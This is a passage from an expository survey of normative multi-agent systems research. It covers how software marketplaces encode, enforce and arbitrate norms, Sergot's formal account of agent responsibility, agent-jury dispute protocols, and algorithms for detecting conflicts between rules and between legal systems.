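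Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to fill this gap with what they called normative structures. They divided a marketplace into activities such as negotiation, payment and delivery. Each activity has its own list of the messages agents have sent and the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in force. Other rules carry the effects of an event from one activity to another so that, for example, signing a contract in one activity can create a duty to ship goods in the delivery activity.

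In their example, the delivery activity's list shows at time 20 that a warehouse manager, Kev, must deliver 50 kilograms of copper to Bob by time 30 and must not deliver 25 kilograms of iron to Ann before then. At time 30, a program looks for a matching delivery message, and if there is none, Kev has violated his obligation. The program needs only the delivery activity's own list for this check. If some information elsewhere becomes unavailable, the system loses some functions but keeps running.

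Distributing the system meant that rules from different activities could contradict each other, so the researchers had to write an algorithm to detect and resolve these conflicts. They also assumed that agents report their actions truthfully, so distribution did not help the system verify what happened outside it.

The idea had not become standard by 2013. Alechina and colleagues reviewed the main architectures for specifying such systems that year, and every one was still based on the assumption that the system maintains its norms centrally.

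### Order without coded law

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi promoted a different view of norms, in which formal enforcement is often unnecessary. *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) calls this view interactionist and contrasts it with a "legalistic" view, in which a designer imposes norms from above and agents comply mostly because of sanctions. On the interactionist view, norms can emerge from below as regularities in behaviour. Agents conform because their goals coincide, because they share values, or because they feel part of a group. If an agent deviates, blame and spontaneous exclusion are often enough, without an official to punish it.

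Castelfranchi also warned against formalising what works informally. Norms are general and cannot cover every case, so a system that builds them all into software will sometimes block useful behaviour. Boella and colleagues add that every norm takes resources to process, communicate, maintain and enforce. They think that when violations increase, the community should typically change or remove the norm rather than enforce it more strictly. For instance, if half the sellers in a data market miss a one-hour delivery deadline, the deadline may be too short.

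They place both views on a scale of five levels:

1. The designer imposes the norms before the system starts, and the system enforces them automatically.
2. The system represents norms explicitly, so agents can communicate and negotiate about them and form simple organisations.
3. Agents can add and remove norms by following the system's own rules for doing so.
4. Norms become part of a social reality that the agents create through their interactions.
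5. Norms create a new moral reality.

According to Boella and colleagues, existing systems in 2008 were still at one of the first three levels, and research was moving to the fourth. They said little about the fifth except that it would go beyond teaching machines to follow existing ethics. Higher levels give agents more control over their norms and take much more work to build, but the scale doesn't imply that they would settle a dispute over $12 any better.

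The evidence for the interactionist view came mainly from people in online worlds. Boella and colleagues describe a battle in the online game *EverQuest*, whose owner, Sony, had intended a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable. Close to 200 players from rival groups worked together and nearly killed it before Sony intervened to save it. Sony let them kill it the next day. The episode shows that people can organise themselves on a large scale without a rule requiring it. But the players all wanted the same thing, so it is weak evidence on whether blame would restrain someone who profits by breaking a rule.

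At a workshop on the subject, over half of the votes for the next generation of scenarios went to social ones such as virtual communities, and fewer than a fifth went to conventional electronic commerce. Boella and colleagues point out that online contracts can rely on human law for their validity, whereas a virtual community usually has to develop its own rules, except in serious cases such as fraud. Their argument for informal norms is therefore strongest in communities where members meet repeatedly and care what others think, and weaker for two purchasing programs that trade only once.

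### Agents that leave or change their names

An open system usually lets agents come and go, which challenges every method described so far. Derakhshan and colleagues see this as an advantage because agents can "vote with their feet", so those that stay can be taken to have accepted the norms. But an agent can also break a norm, leave, and return under another name.

Suppose the sanction for dirty records is $60, which satisfies the deterrence condition when the gain is $30 and the detection rate is 0.6. The seller's agent keeps no money in the marketplace, and a new account costs $5. If convicted, the agent abandons its account and opens another, so it loses at most $5. The expected penalty is then $3, and cheating is profitable. The marketplace could solve this by requiring a deposit of more than $50 and keeping it after a conviction. This would work however many names the agent used, but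 it would also shut out honest sellers that can't afford the deposit.

Exclusion and reputation have a similar weakness, because they deter only agents that expect enough future business. Suppose a good reputation lets a seller earn $2 more per order than a newcomer, and one detected breach destroys it. If cheating saves $30 and is detected 60% of the time, a seller that expects 40 more orders has reason to behave, since its expected loss is 60% of $80, or $48. With only ten orders to come, the expected loss is $12, so the seller gains by cheating. Reputation deters this seller only while it expects more than 25 further orders, and it doesn't deter an agent that planned to leave from the start.

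A community can respond by distrusting all newcomers. Boella and colleagues quote an account of an online world where troublemakers used a series of short-lived characters to run scams. Other players became highly suspicious of newcomers and formed virtual gated communities, which gave established members some protection but put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

The grievance procedure in mWater avoids the problem by assuming that the parties can be identified. Criado and colleagues say that the procedure cannot deal with anonymous agents, because the institution has to identify the parties before it can summon them. This condition is hard to meet in an open system, since somebody must check who is behind each account.

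Regimentation is the method that works best when agents can change their names. A governor that blocks payment requests before delivery blocks them from every agent, whatever its history. Regimentation can also protect against some agents leaving the system. If the marketplace will not pass an order to the seller until the buyer has put $400 in escrow, the buyer's agent cannot take the records and leave without paying.

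### What the AgentLink roadmaps expected

AgentLink, a research network funded by the European Commission, published two long reports on where agent technology was heading. The reports show how much researchers expected of norms and institutions at the time.

Luck, McBurney and Preist (2003), in *Agent Technology*, observed that human societies create institutions to cope with strangers, failures and change. They wrote that the next challenge was to develop computational counterparts of "norms, legislation, authorities, enforcement" to support electronic institutions. They listed reputation, norms backed by sanctions, protocols that nobody gains by breaking, and electronic contracts as ways to make users trust open systems. They noted that a third party might have to impose the sanctions, and that "the status of electronic contracts negotiated between automated entities" was legally unsettled.

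They also predicted that systems would begin to cross company boundaries between 2003 and 2005, with participants known in advance. From about 2006 to 2008, particular fields such as electronic commerce would have open systems that accepted any agent able to meet published standards. "Truly open" systems spanning many fields would follow from about 2009.

The second roadmap, *Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and colleagues, 2005), was more subdued. It placed norm-based systems and electronic institutions in the "trough of disillusionment", the stage when a technology has fallen short of its promoters' promises and many observers lose interest. It described both as "not yet finding roles in most mainstream business applications". Its survey of experts suggested that trust and legal issues were holding back commercial adoption. The report still called for more work on norms, legislation, authorities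 and enforcement, and presented its timetable as one possible path, not a prediction.

It also suggested that progress was slow because companies had plenty of uses for closed systems. Three insurers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, for example, used agents to exchange information about cross-border car accidents. The agents released data only to requesters with the right permissions, and the time needed to identify a client and claim fell from six months to two minutes. The insurers knew one another and had commissioned the system together, so they could regiment access and had little need for a judge.

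The 2003 roadmap gave 2009 as the date for truly open systems. By 2013, researchers had many more languages and tools for writing norms, but they had tested the tools for checking whether a set of norms was coherent only in small, though fairly realistic, case studies. Alechina and colleagues were still asking what it would take to handle the workload of real users.

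## Assigning fault and arbitrating between agents, 2007 to 2008

A marketplace where agents can break rules needs a way to determine which agent caused a breach and who should judge the complaint. Researchers at Imperial College London addressed both problems in *Engineering Societies in the Agents World VIII*, a volume edited by Artikis, O'Hare and colleagues (2008) from a 2007 workshop in Athens. Marek Sergot analyses which agent is responsible when a group of agents breaks a rule. Jeremy Pitt, Daniel Ramirez-Cano, Lloyd Kamara and Brendan Neville specify a procedure in which agents sit as jurors and settle disputes between trading partners.

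### Two rooms and a narrow door

Sergot's example has two rooms, left and right, joined by a door that only one agent can pass through at a time. Two male agents, M1 and M2, and one female agent, F, move between the rooms. A rule forbids a male and a female from being alone together in a room. Nothing physically prevents the agents from breaking this rule, and four of their eight possible arrangements violate it.

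If all three start on the left and M2 walks out, leaving M1 alone with F, M2 seems to be at fault. But if the door were wide enough for two, M1 could have followed M2 out, and it would be harder to say who was at fault. The rule doesn't help, because it describes the whole system and gives no instruction to any one agent.

Sergot therefore separates system norms, which express what the designer wants overall, from agent-specific norms, which tell each agent what to do. An agent-specific norm has to refer to things the agent can sense and actions it can perform. An agent can't obey "never let a male and a female be alone together", because it can't predict where the others will go. But it can obey a recovery rule that applies when it is alone with an agent of the opposite sex. The rule tells a male to move to the room on his left and a female to move to the room on her right, or to stay put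 if there is no such room.

Now suppose M1 and F are alone on the left and M2 is on the right. M1 must stay, F must move right, and M2 may do as it likes. Since only one agent can use the door, there are four possibilities:

| What happens | Which agents break their own norms | Is the system norm still broken afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| F moves right | None | Yes, F is now alone with M2 |
| Nobody moves | F, who could have moved | Yes, F is still alone with M1 |
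| M1 moves right | M1, who could have stayed, and F, whose way is blocked | No |
| M2 moves left | F, whose way is blocked | No |

In the first row, every agent obeys its instructions, but the system stays in breach. In the third, M1 brings the system into compliance by disobeying. A judge who looked only at the outcome would blame F in the first case, even though it obeyed, and credit M1 in the third.

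The table also separates two kinds of breach. An agent's breach is unavoidable if, given what every other agent did, anything it could have done would have broken its norm. If some alternative would have complied, Sergot calls the breach "sub-standard". F's failure to move is sub-standard when nobody else uses the door and unavoidable when M1 or M2 is in the way.

Sergot accepts that a good set of rules would never give a single agent norms that contradict each other, leaving it no way to comply. But he argues that good rules can still put an agent in an impossible position when agents act independently and their actions conflict, because no designer can anticipate every combination of actions, even in a world of two rooms.

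Sergot insists that an agent's norms give the same verdict whenever the agent does the same thing in the same situation, which he calls the absence of moral luck. In his example, one agent fires a loaded gun at another, and the shot may kill, miss or misfire. A system norm may prohibit only the fatal shot, but the shooter's own norm must treat all three alike, since the shooter did the same thing each time. He defends this as a practical requirement, because a norm can guide an agent only through what the agent controls.

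If the network might damage the file on the way, the requirement would rule out "make sure that clean records arrive" as a norm for the seller's agent in the German company's order. It would allow "send only a file that has passed the check", but the marketplace would still need a separate rule about who bears the loss when a good file arrives damaged.

### A formula for "brings it about"

To make these judgements computable, Sergot defined two versions of "agent x brings it about that φ". Here φ (phi) is a property of a step, and a step consists of everything the agents do at one moment, together with the situations before and after. In slightly simplified notation, the definitions are:

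```
E(x) φ    =   [x] φ   and not   [alt] φ

E+(x) φ   =   [x] φ   and not   [others] φ
```

Each expression in square brackets covers a set of steps that were possible from the same starting point:

- `[x] φ` means that φ is true of every possible step in which x does what it actually did.
- `[alt] φ` means that φ is true of every possible step, whatever anyone does.
- `[others] φ` means that φ is true of every possible step in which all the agents except x do what they actually did.

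E means that x's action guaranteed φ and that φ was not inevitable. The stricter E+ means that x's action guaranteed φ and that φ might not have happened if x alone had acted differently.

Sergot illustrates the difference between E and E+ with two agents pushing on a spring-loaded door, each strong enough to hold it shut. E is true of both, since either one's push guarantees that the door stays shut and it would spring open if neither pushed. E+ is true of neither, because if one stopped pushing, the other would still hold the door shut. At most one agent can satisfy E+ for a given result, so E+ expresses sole responsibility. A breach is sub-standard when E+ holds between an agent and the breach of its own norm.

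A judge could use this in a case of late delivery. Suppose the seller's agent can upload the file only while the buyer's agent keeps a link open, and the deadline passes without an upload. If the link was open, the seller's agent alone brought about the failure, and E+ is true of it. If the link was closed, the seller's breach was unavoidable. E+ is then true of neither agent, but E is true of both, because either a closed link or a failure to upload guarantees that no file arrives.

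The seller's agent might reply that the buyer made it fail. Sergot distinguishes three claims of this kind. The weakest is that the agent did it but was not solely responsible. A stronger claim is that the other agents, between them, acted in such a way that whatever this agent did would bring about the result. The strongest is that a single other agent acted in that way. All three are true when the buyer's agent keeps the link closed. The strongest is the most useful to a seller seeking compensation, because it identifies who should pay.

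The formulas leave out much that a human judge would consider. Sergot deliberately ignored what agents know and intend, so that the analysis would also cover simple devices that do no reasoning. An agent that sends bad records by mistake therefore gets the same verdict as one that sends them to cheat. His example also doesn't record attempts. When M2 comes through the door, F's breach is unavoidable whether F was waiting to leave or intended to stay. Likewise, a seller that never tried to upload the file would have the same excuse as one that tried repeatedly, unless the designer added attempts to the model as separate actions.

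A group can also be responsible. If all three agents are on the left and M1 and M2 both stay there, the two together guarantee that the system norm holds, but neither guarantees it alone, since the other might leave. Sergot's *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems* (2010) extended the account to groups and identified several forms of collective agency that need no shared intention.

Sergot and his colleague Robert Craven used software to evaluate such formulas on every possible step of the rooms example. In a version where the recovery rule binds all three agents whenever any pair is alone, they found that F never commits an avoidable breach as long as M1 and M2 commit none, which is not obvious from the rules. Sergot attributes this to the simplicity of the example, but it shows that the behaviour of some agents can be enough to prevent avoidable breaches by another without any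 sanction.

Sergot acknowledges that the method scales badly. Three agents in two rooms can be arranged in 2³, or eight, ways. With twenty agents in ten rooms there are 10²⁰ arrangements, too many to check one by one. He suggests building a smaller model for each agent by merging the situations that agent can't tell apart.

### Settling a dispute without a court

Sergot's analysis would help a judge, but it doesn't cover who the judge should be. Pitt and colleagues proposed that the agents judge one another. Their proposal was for virtual organisations, in which independent firms work together through a network, as in a supply chain that adjusts itself to demand. The firms will sometimes disagree about whether one of them has broken a rule. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and they would probably stop doing business with each other.

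The work was part of ALIS, a research project funded by the European Union. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, ALIS aimed to make legal systems easier for citizens and companies to use. Its subjects included conflict prevention, law-making and alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court. Pitt and colleagues wanted a lightweight form of alternative dispute resolution for disagreements over contracts, payments and intellectual property where the sums were too small to justify litigation.

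A case begins when one party serves a writ on the other. Either side can then propose one of three ways to settle it. In negotiation, the parties try to agree between themselves. In mediation, they negotiate through a third party. In arbitration, a panel of agents hears the case and makes an award, which is final unless the parties have provided for an appeal.

A party may reject a proposal to negotiate or mediate, but it is not permitted to reject arbitration, so either side can always insist on a panel. To secure this right, the rules must also deny the other party the power to reject arbitration, because a rejection that was only forbidden would still take effect.

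### Choosing the jurors

The parties choose the panel from a pool of agents, which can be open to every member of the organisation or only to those with suitable qualifications, such as experience of earlier cases. They choose in three stages, adapted from the arbitration practice of the World Intellectual Property Organization.

Each party first nominates a list of arbitrators in order of preference. Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules for this in the Event Calculus, the notation for working out what holds at a given time. One rule gives a party the power to nominate if four conditions hold: it is a litigator in the case, the parties have agreed on a method, the method is arbitration, and the party has not already nominated anyone. A second rule moves the case to its next stage. Slightly simplified, it reads:

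```
initiates(nominate(L1, C, N), status(C, nominated), T)
       if  holdsAt(power(L1, nominate(L1, C, N)), T)
       and length(N) > 5  and  length(N) < 13
       and the other litigator has already nominated
```

When litigator L1 nominates the list N in case C, the case's status becomes "nominated" if L1 has the power to nominate, the list contains 6 to 12 names, and the other side has already put forward its own list. An agent can send a list of five names, but the case will not advance.

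Each party may then veto names on the other's list, and the other party replaces them. The parties then take turns striking names until the panel reaches the required size, normally twelve. For a panel of twelve, they strike no names if each list has the minimum of six, and twelve names if each has the maximum of twelve. One more arbitrator serves as chair.

Pitt and colleagues calculated that the exchange up to this point takes at most 35 messages, assuming that each side vetoes no more than three names and that the parties agree on a method by the third proposal. The total consists of one message for the writ, six for proposing a method (two proposals that fail and one that succeeds, with a reply to each), two for the nominations, twelve for the vetoes, two to declare the vetoes finished, and twelve for the strikes.

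The bound allows a computer to check the rules by exhaustive search. Pitt and colleagues propose using a planning program to search for any sequence of up to 35 steps that ends with more than twelve jurors. If the program found none, they would conclude that no such sequence exists. They present this as a proof sketch and do not report running the program. The search also covers only panels that are too large, so it would miss a fault in the rules that produced a panel of four.

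### From opinions to an award

The parties present their arguments, evidence and demands. Each juror then forms an opinion, represented as a number from 0 (total disagreement) to 1 (total agreement). Each juror also has a confidence value between 0 and 1 for every juror, including itself. The jurors exchange opinions, and each adjusts its own, giving more weight to the jurors it has more confidence in. They repeat this until they agree.

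Jurors may use different formulas for the adjustment. The simplest would be a weighted average. Suppose the question is whether the German company should get a $12 discount for its 300 bad records. One juror starts at 0.9 and gives its own opinion a weight of 0.5. It gives weights of 0.3 and 0.2 to two colleagues whose opinions are 0.4 and 0.1. Its new opinion is:

```
(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1)  =  0.59
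```

The other jurors update in the same round, and the process continues. Pitt and colleagues show one simulated jury in which all the opinions converge on the same value, and another in which they settle into separate groups, producing a hung jury. A jury can hang when some jurors are so confident in themselves that they hardly respond to the others.

After deliberating, the jurors vote under a protocol that members of the same group had published in 2006. It sets out the powers, permissions and obligations of the chair and the voters. In the majority version, the chair must declare a motion carried if there are more votes for it than against it. For unanimity, Pitt and colleagues require instead that there be no votes against. As written, the new rule would have the unintended effect of obliging the chair to declare a motion carried even if nobody had voted. Requiring at least one vote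 in favour would fix this.

The larger weakness is that averaging takes account of jurors' influence but not their reasons. A juror that is wrong but widely trusted will pull the panel towards its error, and the resulting agreement will look the same as agreement on the right answer. Pitt and colleagues concede that their method poorly represents how jurors reason about the facts. They suggest combining it with formal argumentation, in which a program works out which arguments survive the objections to them. Jurors' confidence in one another would then be used only to choose between surviving arguments that still conflict.

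### The comparison with human juries

To see whether the procedure was fair, Pitt and colleagues compared it with the 19 standards in the American Bar Association's *Principles for Juries and Jury Trials* (2005). They thought a design that respected these principles could be considered, in some sense, fair and trustworthy.

The protocol does well on the principles that translate directly into rules. The right to a jury corresponds to the right to insist on arbitration, the standard of twelve jurors to the normal panel size, and the standard of unanimity to the amended voting rule. In civil cases, the American Bar Association also accepts as few as six jurors and, after a reasonable period of deliberation, a verdict supported by five-sixths of the jury. The protocol could adopt either variation by changing a number.

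Other principles have no simple counterpart. Human jurors must not discuss a case outside the jury room. Pitt and colleagues would disqualify an agent that did so, but they didn't want to monitor all communication between jurors and didn't say how a violation would be detected. This matters in an open system because nobody can inspect a juror to check whether it is exchanging messages with one of the parties.

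Pitt and colleagues considered only the first eight principles, because they thought the rest concerned human trials more directly. Two of the principles they skipped are as relevant to fairness as any they used. Principle 10 calls for random selection at every stage of choosing jurors. Principle 11 calls for an impartial jury, and under it a court should remove any juror who has an interest in the outcome or may be biased, with no limit on the number of such challenges. In the protocol, the parties choose the jurors, and Pitt and colleagues expect each side to pick sympathetic ones. Party-chosen judges are normal in arbitration, so this is not necessarily a defect, but the comparison with the principles gives little support to the claim of fairness.

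Pitt and colleagues also noted that a jury of software agents need not be limited to twelve members. Athenian juries had a thousand or more citizens, and an online community could make every member a juror in every dispute, which would be far too expensive with people. Even agents would have to be very cheap to run, since twelve jurors at a dollar each would use up the whole $12 in dispute over the bad records. A larger jury would be more reliable only if its members made different mistakes, so a thousand copies of one program would add very little.

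### What the design left open

The protocol assumes that a complete formal vocabulary exists for the relevant facts and laws, and that both parties use it to present their cases. This excludes many of the disputes that most need a judge, such as the one over the meaning of "cleaned" in the data order. If the shared vocabulary defined the word, the jurors would not have to decide what it meant, and if it didn't, the parties could not state their disagreement in the form the protocol requires.

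A hung jury is the next gap. Pitt and colleagues list four possible remedies:

1. The chair makes the final decision.
2. More expert arbitrators join the panel.
3. The parties supply more evidence.
4. The organisation starts a procedure to make a new rule, on the ground that the case has exposed a question the existing rules do not answer.

They had not tested any of these. The first guarantees a decision, but it gives a single agent control of the result, and they had presented the absence of a single judge as a protection against manipulation. Extra arbitrators or evidence might help if the jurors lack information, but would do less for a panel that is deadlocked because its members ignore one another. A new rule would help with future cases, but applying it to the current one would judge the parties by a rule that did not exist when they acted.

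Human courts face the same problem. Under the American Bar Association's *Principles for Juries and Jury Trials* (revised 2023), jurors who report an apparent impasse should be offered assistance, which a judge can provide. Pitt and colleagues write that nothing in ALIS corresponds to a court, and they assign the duty to protect the jury system to the people who design and maintain the software. These people would publish the procedures, the system's performance and the terms of use, and users would decide whether to accept them. That may be enough for someone choosing a system, but it offers less to a party that believes the operator has tampered with the pool of jurors, because that party can complain only to the operator.

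The protocol also ends at the award, with no step for transferring money or making the loser comply. Whether a national court would enforce the decision depends on national law. Pitt and colleagues had built one system that combined the protocol with strategies for forming opinions. They called the preliminary results encouraging, but gave no figures for how many disputes the system had handled or how good its decisions were.

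The remaining gap is control over changes to the rules. Pitt and colleagues treat panel size as a parameter that the agents could change while the system is running. Whoever controls such changes could also control the outcome of cases. A group of sellers with enough votes could reduce the panel to three, replace unanimity with a majority, or change who qualifies as a juror just before a buyer's complaint came up. Pitt and colleagues recognised that someone had to protect the integrity of "the rules which allow the rules to be changed", but left the problem outside the scope of their chapter.

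## When rules conflict and legal systems overlap, 2007 to 2015

The German company's agent faces a normative conflict if the marketplace requires it to pay for the 10,000 records and the company forbids payment because 300 of them failed the check. Between 2007 and 2015, researchers wrote programs that detect such conflicts and adjust the rules to remove them. Some then worked on the harder case of conflicts between rules from different legal systems.

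### Finding and removing an overlap

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, gave a test that a program can run on any two norms. One must be a prohibition and the other an obligation or a permission. They conflict if three conditions hold:

1. Some agent, role and action fit both norms.
2. Some set of values satisfies the limits in both norms.
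3. The norms are in force at the same time for at least part of their duration.

The program checks the first condition by unification, a standard method for finding values that make two expressions identical. "Any buyer must pay" and "agent G must not pay" unify if G is a buyer.

Their example is about placing a sensor on a grid. An obligation covers positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. A prohibition covers those with X from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. The two overlap where X is from 10 to 50 and Y is from 15 to 40.

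To remove the overlap, the program narrows one of the norms, in this case the prohibition. It takes each limit in the obligation, reverses it, and adds the result to a separate copy of the prohibition:

| Limit in the obligation | Reversed limit | What the copy still forbids |
|---|---|---|
| X is at least 10 | X is below 10 | X from 5 to just under 10, Y from 15 to 40 |
| X is at most 50 | X is above 50 | X from just over 50 to 60, Y from 15 to 40 |
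| Y is at least 5 | Y is below 5 | Nothing, because Y must be at least 15 |
| Y is at most 45 | Y is above 45 | Nothing, because Y must be at most 40 |

The program discards the two empty copies. The other two together forbid everything that the original prohibition did, except where the obligation applies.

This test also flags some pairs of norms that an agent could obey together. If the obligation means "put the sensor somewhere in this area", the agent can choose the point (20, 10) and satisfy both norms. For simplicity, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat a norm as covering every value within its limits, though they note that an obligation normally requires only one. An agent can also comply with both norms when one permits an act and the other forbids it, by not performing the act.

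Other conflicts are indirect, and the program can find them only if someone has specified how actions are related. In a rescue scenario, a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopters must not fly in bad weather. The program finds the conflict because a further rule lists flying a helicopter as one of the steps in an evacuation. It then narrows the flying ban so that the commander may fly to the workers' location despite the bad weather. In an alternative plan, it makes an exception to a ban on sharing intelligence so that another team can send its own helicopters. People then choose between the plans.

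### Which rule gives way

The program also needs to know which norm to narrow. Lawyers have traditional maxims for this: a later rule prevails over an earlier one, a higher authority's rule over a lower authority's, and a specific rule over a general one. Vasconcelos and colleagues encoded the maxims about time and rank as policies. In simplified form, they read:

```
later rule:   narrow N1 and keep N2
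              if  declared(N1) < declared(N2)

higher rule:  narrow N1 and keep N2
              if  rank(authority(N2)) > rank(authority(N1))
```

Each norm records when it was declared and which authority the agent must answer to. The designer ranks these authorities, for example as commander, lieutenant, sergeant and soldier.

Suppose the marketplace adopted its payment rule in March and the German company gave its agent the contrary instruction in June. Under the later-rule policy, the program narrows the payment rule to exclude files that fail the check, and the agent keeps the $400. Under the higher-rule policy, with the marketplace ranked above its members, the program narrows the company's instruction instead, and the agent pays. The marketplace would presumably prefer that ranking and the company would prefer the opposite, but the program has no way to determine which is right and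 can apply either.

The two policies can also contradict each other. When a new norm conflicts with an old one, the algorithm first checks whether any policy would narrow the old norm. If the designer has included both policies, the later-rule policy will normally narrow it, so a sergeant's new order would override a commander's standing order. The designer could prevent this by applying the later-rule policy only to norms from authorities of equal rank.

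Narrowing can also produce a huge number of norms. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, and the new norm is always the one narrowed, it may split into as many as cⁿ copies. With ten norms and four limits each, that is over a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that so many conflicts are unlikely in practice, and suggest capping the number of copies. Removing a norm can take just as much computation. The program has to undo any narrowing the norm caused, so it goes back to the state before the norm was added and adds all the later norms again.

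### Checking the rules in advance

Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that it is impractical to find every conflict before a marketplace opens when agents' actions can create new norms. They were working on an early version of normative structures, in which each activity in the marketplace has its own list of norms and an event in one activity can add a norm to another's list.

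In one example, a client called Jules owes £400 for 350 kilograms of copper. Rod, who manages the warehouse, is banned from delivering anything to Jules. These norms are compatible until Jules pays. The payment triggers a rule that obliges Rod to deliver the copper, which conflicts with the ban.

Gaertner and colleagues analysed such cases by translating the rules into a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data move between places. The places represent activities, and the tokens represent messages and norms. A set of rules is safe if no sequence of actions can put both an obligation to perform an act and a prohibition on it in the same place.

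A program can quickly check a single state of the marketplace for conflicts, but agents could bring about a very large number of states. If they can choose among five messages at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. No fast method can determine in every case whether a Petri net can reach a given state, so Gaertner and colleagues concluded that it is intractable to guarantee at design time that no conflicts will arise.

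Their argument is not quite a proof, because translating a problem into a hard one does not show that the original is hard. There may be an easier way to solve it. To prove that the original is hard, they would have to translate Petri nets into marketplace rules, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz translated a logic puzzle into laws for robots. The conclusion is still plausible for rules in general, and Gaertner and colleagues hoped to find restricted kinds of rules that designers could check in advance.

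In the meantime, they proposed resolving conflicts whenever a norm arrives. What their algorithm does depends on the type of norm:

- It adds a permission without any checks.
- It adds an obligation after comparing it with the existing prohibitions. If a conflicting prohibition covers only one specific act, the algorithm deletes it. If the prohibition is broader, the algorithm writes an exception into it.
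- It adds a broad prohibition with exceptions for any existing obligations that conflict with it.
- It adds a prohibition on one specific act only if no existing obligation conflicts with it.

Rod's ban becomes "deliver nothing to Jules except 350 kilograms of copper". The algorithm goes through an activity's list of norms once, so doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the processing time. Each activity can run the algorithm separately.

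The algorithm is fast partly because it always gives obligations priority over prohibitions. If the marketplace's payment rule and the company's instruction were on the same list, the buyer's agent would have to pay. Gaertner and colleagues note that a designer could reverse this priority.

The algorithm also keeps no record of the prohibitions it deletes, so a prohibition does not come back if someone later cancels the obligation that displaced it. The method of Vasconcelos and colleagues would restore the prohibition, but only by replaying the full history it keeps.

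### Two legal systems, one course of events

All these methods assume that someone can edit the norms, but two trading agents cannot edit German or Delaware law. *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes a program that finds where two legal systems would treat the same events differently, without changing either system.

Each model represents one legal system as a list of facts that hold under its law, such as who owes what and who has permission to act. "Counts as" rules convert physical actions, such as signing a piece of paper, into legal events, and other rules update the list after each event. The program runs one sequence of events through both models and compares the lists at each step. If one system does not recognise an event, the program gives that system an empty event to keep the two models in step.

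In the test case, an Italian company buys software from a British one. It must pay €1,000 by a deadline or face a penalty of €10,000. It pays only €500, and the British company demands the penalty. A judge reduces the penalty to €5,000, the actual loss. Only the Italian model recognises the judge's power to do this, so the buyer owes €5,000 under the Italian model and €10,000 under the British one. A company that knew this in advance could choose the governing law accordingly.

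These two models run independently. *Legal Conflict Detection in Interacting Legal Systems*, a related paper by Li, Balke and colleagues, added bridge rules, by which an event in one system can cause an event in another. It also distinguished weak conflicts from strong ones. In a weak conflict, one system permits what another forbids, so an agent can comply with both by not acting. In a strong conflict, one system requires what another forbids, so the agent breaks a rule whether or not it acts.

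In one example, Facebook's Irish subsidiary shared users' data with the US National Security Agency. Bridge rules classify sharing without consent as data export under European Union privacy law and as data collection under US surveillance law. US law requires companies to cooperate with surveillance, while EU law allows exports only with adequate protection. The model assumes that the agency cannot guarantee this protection, so the program reports a conflict.

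### Choosing one law for the case

Courts usually deal with foreign law by selecting one country's law for the case, without merging the two systems or ranking one above the other. The rules for doing this are known as private international law. Phan Minh Dung and Giovanni Sartor, whose example of a British software seller and an Italian buyer Li and colleagues borrowed, expressed these rules in a form of logic called modular argumentation. They divide each legal system into modules, and one module can call another and use its answer. Written for a German court and slightly simplified, their main rule reads:

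```
decision(Case, Court, Result)
   if  call(jurisdiction(germany) + Case,  hasJurisdiction(germany))
   and call(competence(germany) + Case,    hasCompetence(Court))
   and call(choiceOfLaw(germany) + Case,   applicableLaw(L))
   and call(substance(L) + Case,           Result)
```

The court must establish whether German courts may hear the case, whether it is the right German court, which law applies, and what result that law gives. That law can come from any jurisdiction, so a German court can reach a result under Delaware law.

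Suppose the Delaware seller sues in Germany for its $400. The German courts have jurisdiction because the buyer, who is the defendant, is based there, and the competent court is the one for the buyer's district. The agents chose Delaware law, so L is Delaware. If they had not chosen a law, the program would identify the party whose performance characterises the contract. This is the seller, because it supplies the records while the buyer only pays, so L would normally still be Delaware.

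The program then calls Delaware's module with the facts of the order, but two laws give conflicting results. The buyer might owe nothing under Delaware's own sales statute, but would probably owe $388 under the United Nations sales convention.

Dung and Sartor allowed for disagreements of this kind. They put each competing interpretation in its own module, and the program reports every result that a defensible set of arguments supports, which in this case would be both outcomes. That would be useful to a lawyer, but a program holding $400 in escrow needs a single figure.

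The result can also depend on where the case begins. If the German company had already paid and sued for a refund in Delaware, the court there would apply Delaware's rules on jurisdiction and choice of law. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a claimant picks a court for this reason.

Dung and Sartor left out the exceptional cases in which a court refuses to apply part of the foreign law it has selected or overrides that law with one of its own mandatory rules. Their model would therefore miss the effect of European data-protection law if the 10,000 records held personal details.

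Dung and Sartor also suggested using the same approach between electronic marketplaces, but left this idea for later research. If an agent from one marketplace buys from an agent in another, the two marketplaces could agree in advance which of them will decide disputes and whose rules it will apply. The marketplaces would have to agree on far fewer points than if they wrote a common rulebook.

### What the logic takes for granted

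These methods work only if someone has translated the law into logic correctly. The British model built by Li and colleagues enforces the €10,000 penalty in full. But English courts have long refused to enforce penalties, and in a 1915 case the House of Lords gave as a standard example a clause that charges a larger sum for failing to pay a smaller one. An English court would probably have refused to award the €10,000, so the program may have found a conflict that does not exist.

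The Facebook example depends on the assumption that the shared data was inadequately protected. Li and colleagues entered this disputed legal point as a fact, so their program could not have helped to settle it. They mention that the Irish data-protection authority had recently found no breach of EU law in the sharing. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the transfer arrangement on which the authority had relied.

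Comparing two legal systems also requires a shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues assume that someone has already matched the concepts in the two systems, so that "compensation", for example, means the same in both. Years later, there was still no standard way to match them. In 2020, Calegari, Omicini and Sartor warned in *Computable Law as Argumentation-based MAS* that there are many ways to decide what counts as the law and to represent it for a machine.

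The higher-rule policy requires an agreed ranking of authorities. A marketplace can impose one on its members, but it cannot make a German court rank the marketplace's rules above German law. Private international law needs no such ranking because states already have rules about when to apply one another's laws. In the modular logic, a German court would call a marketplace's module only if German law required it to.

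### Ostrom's principles

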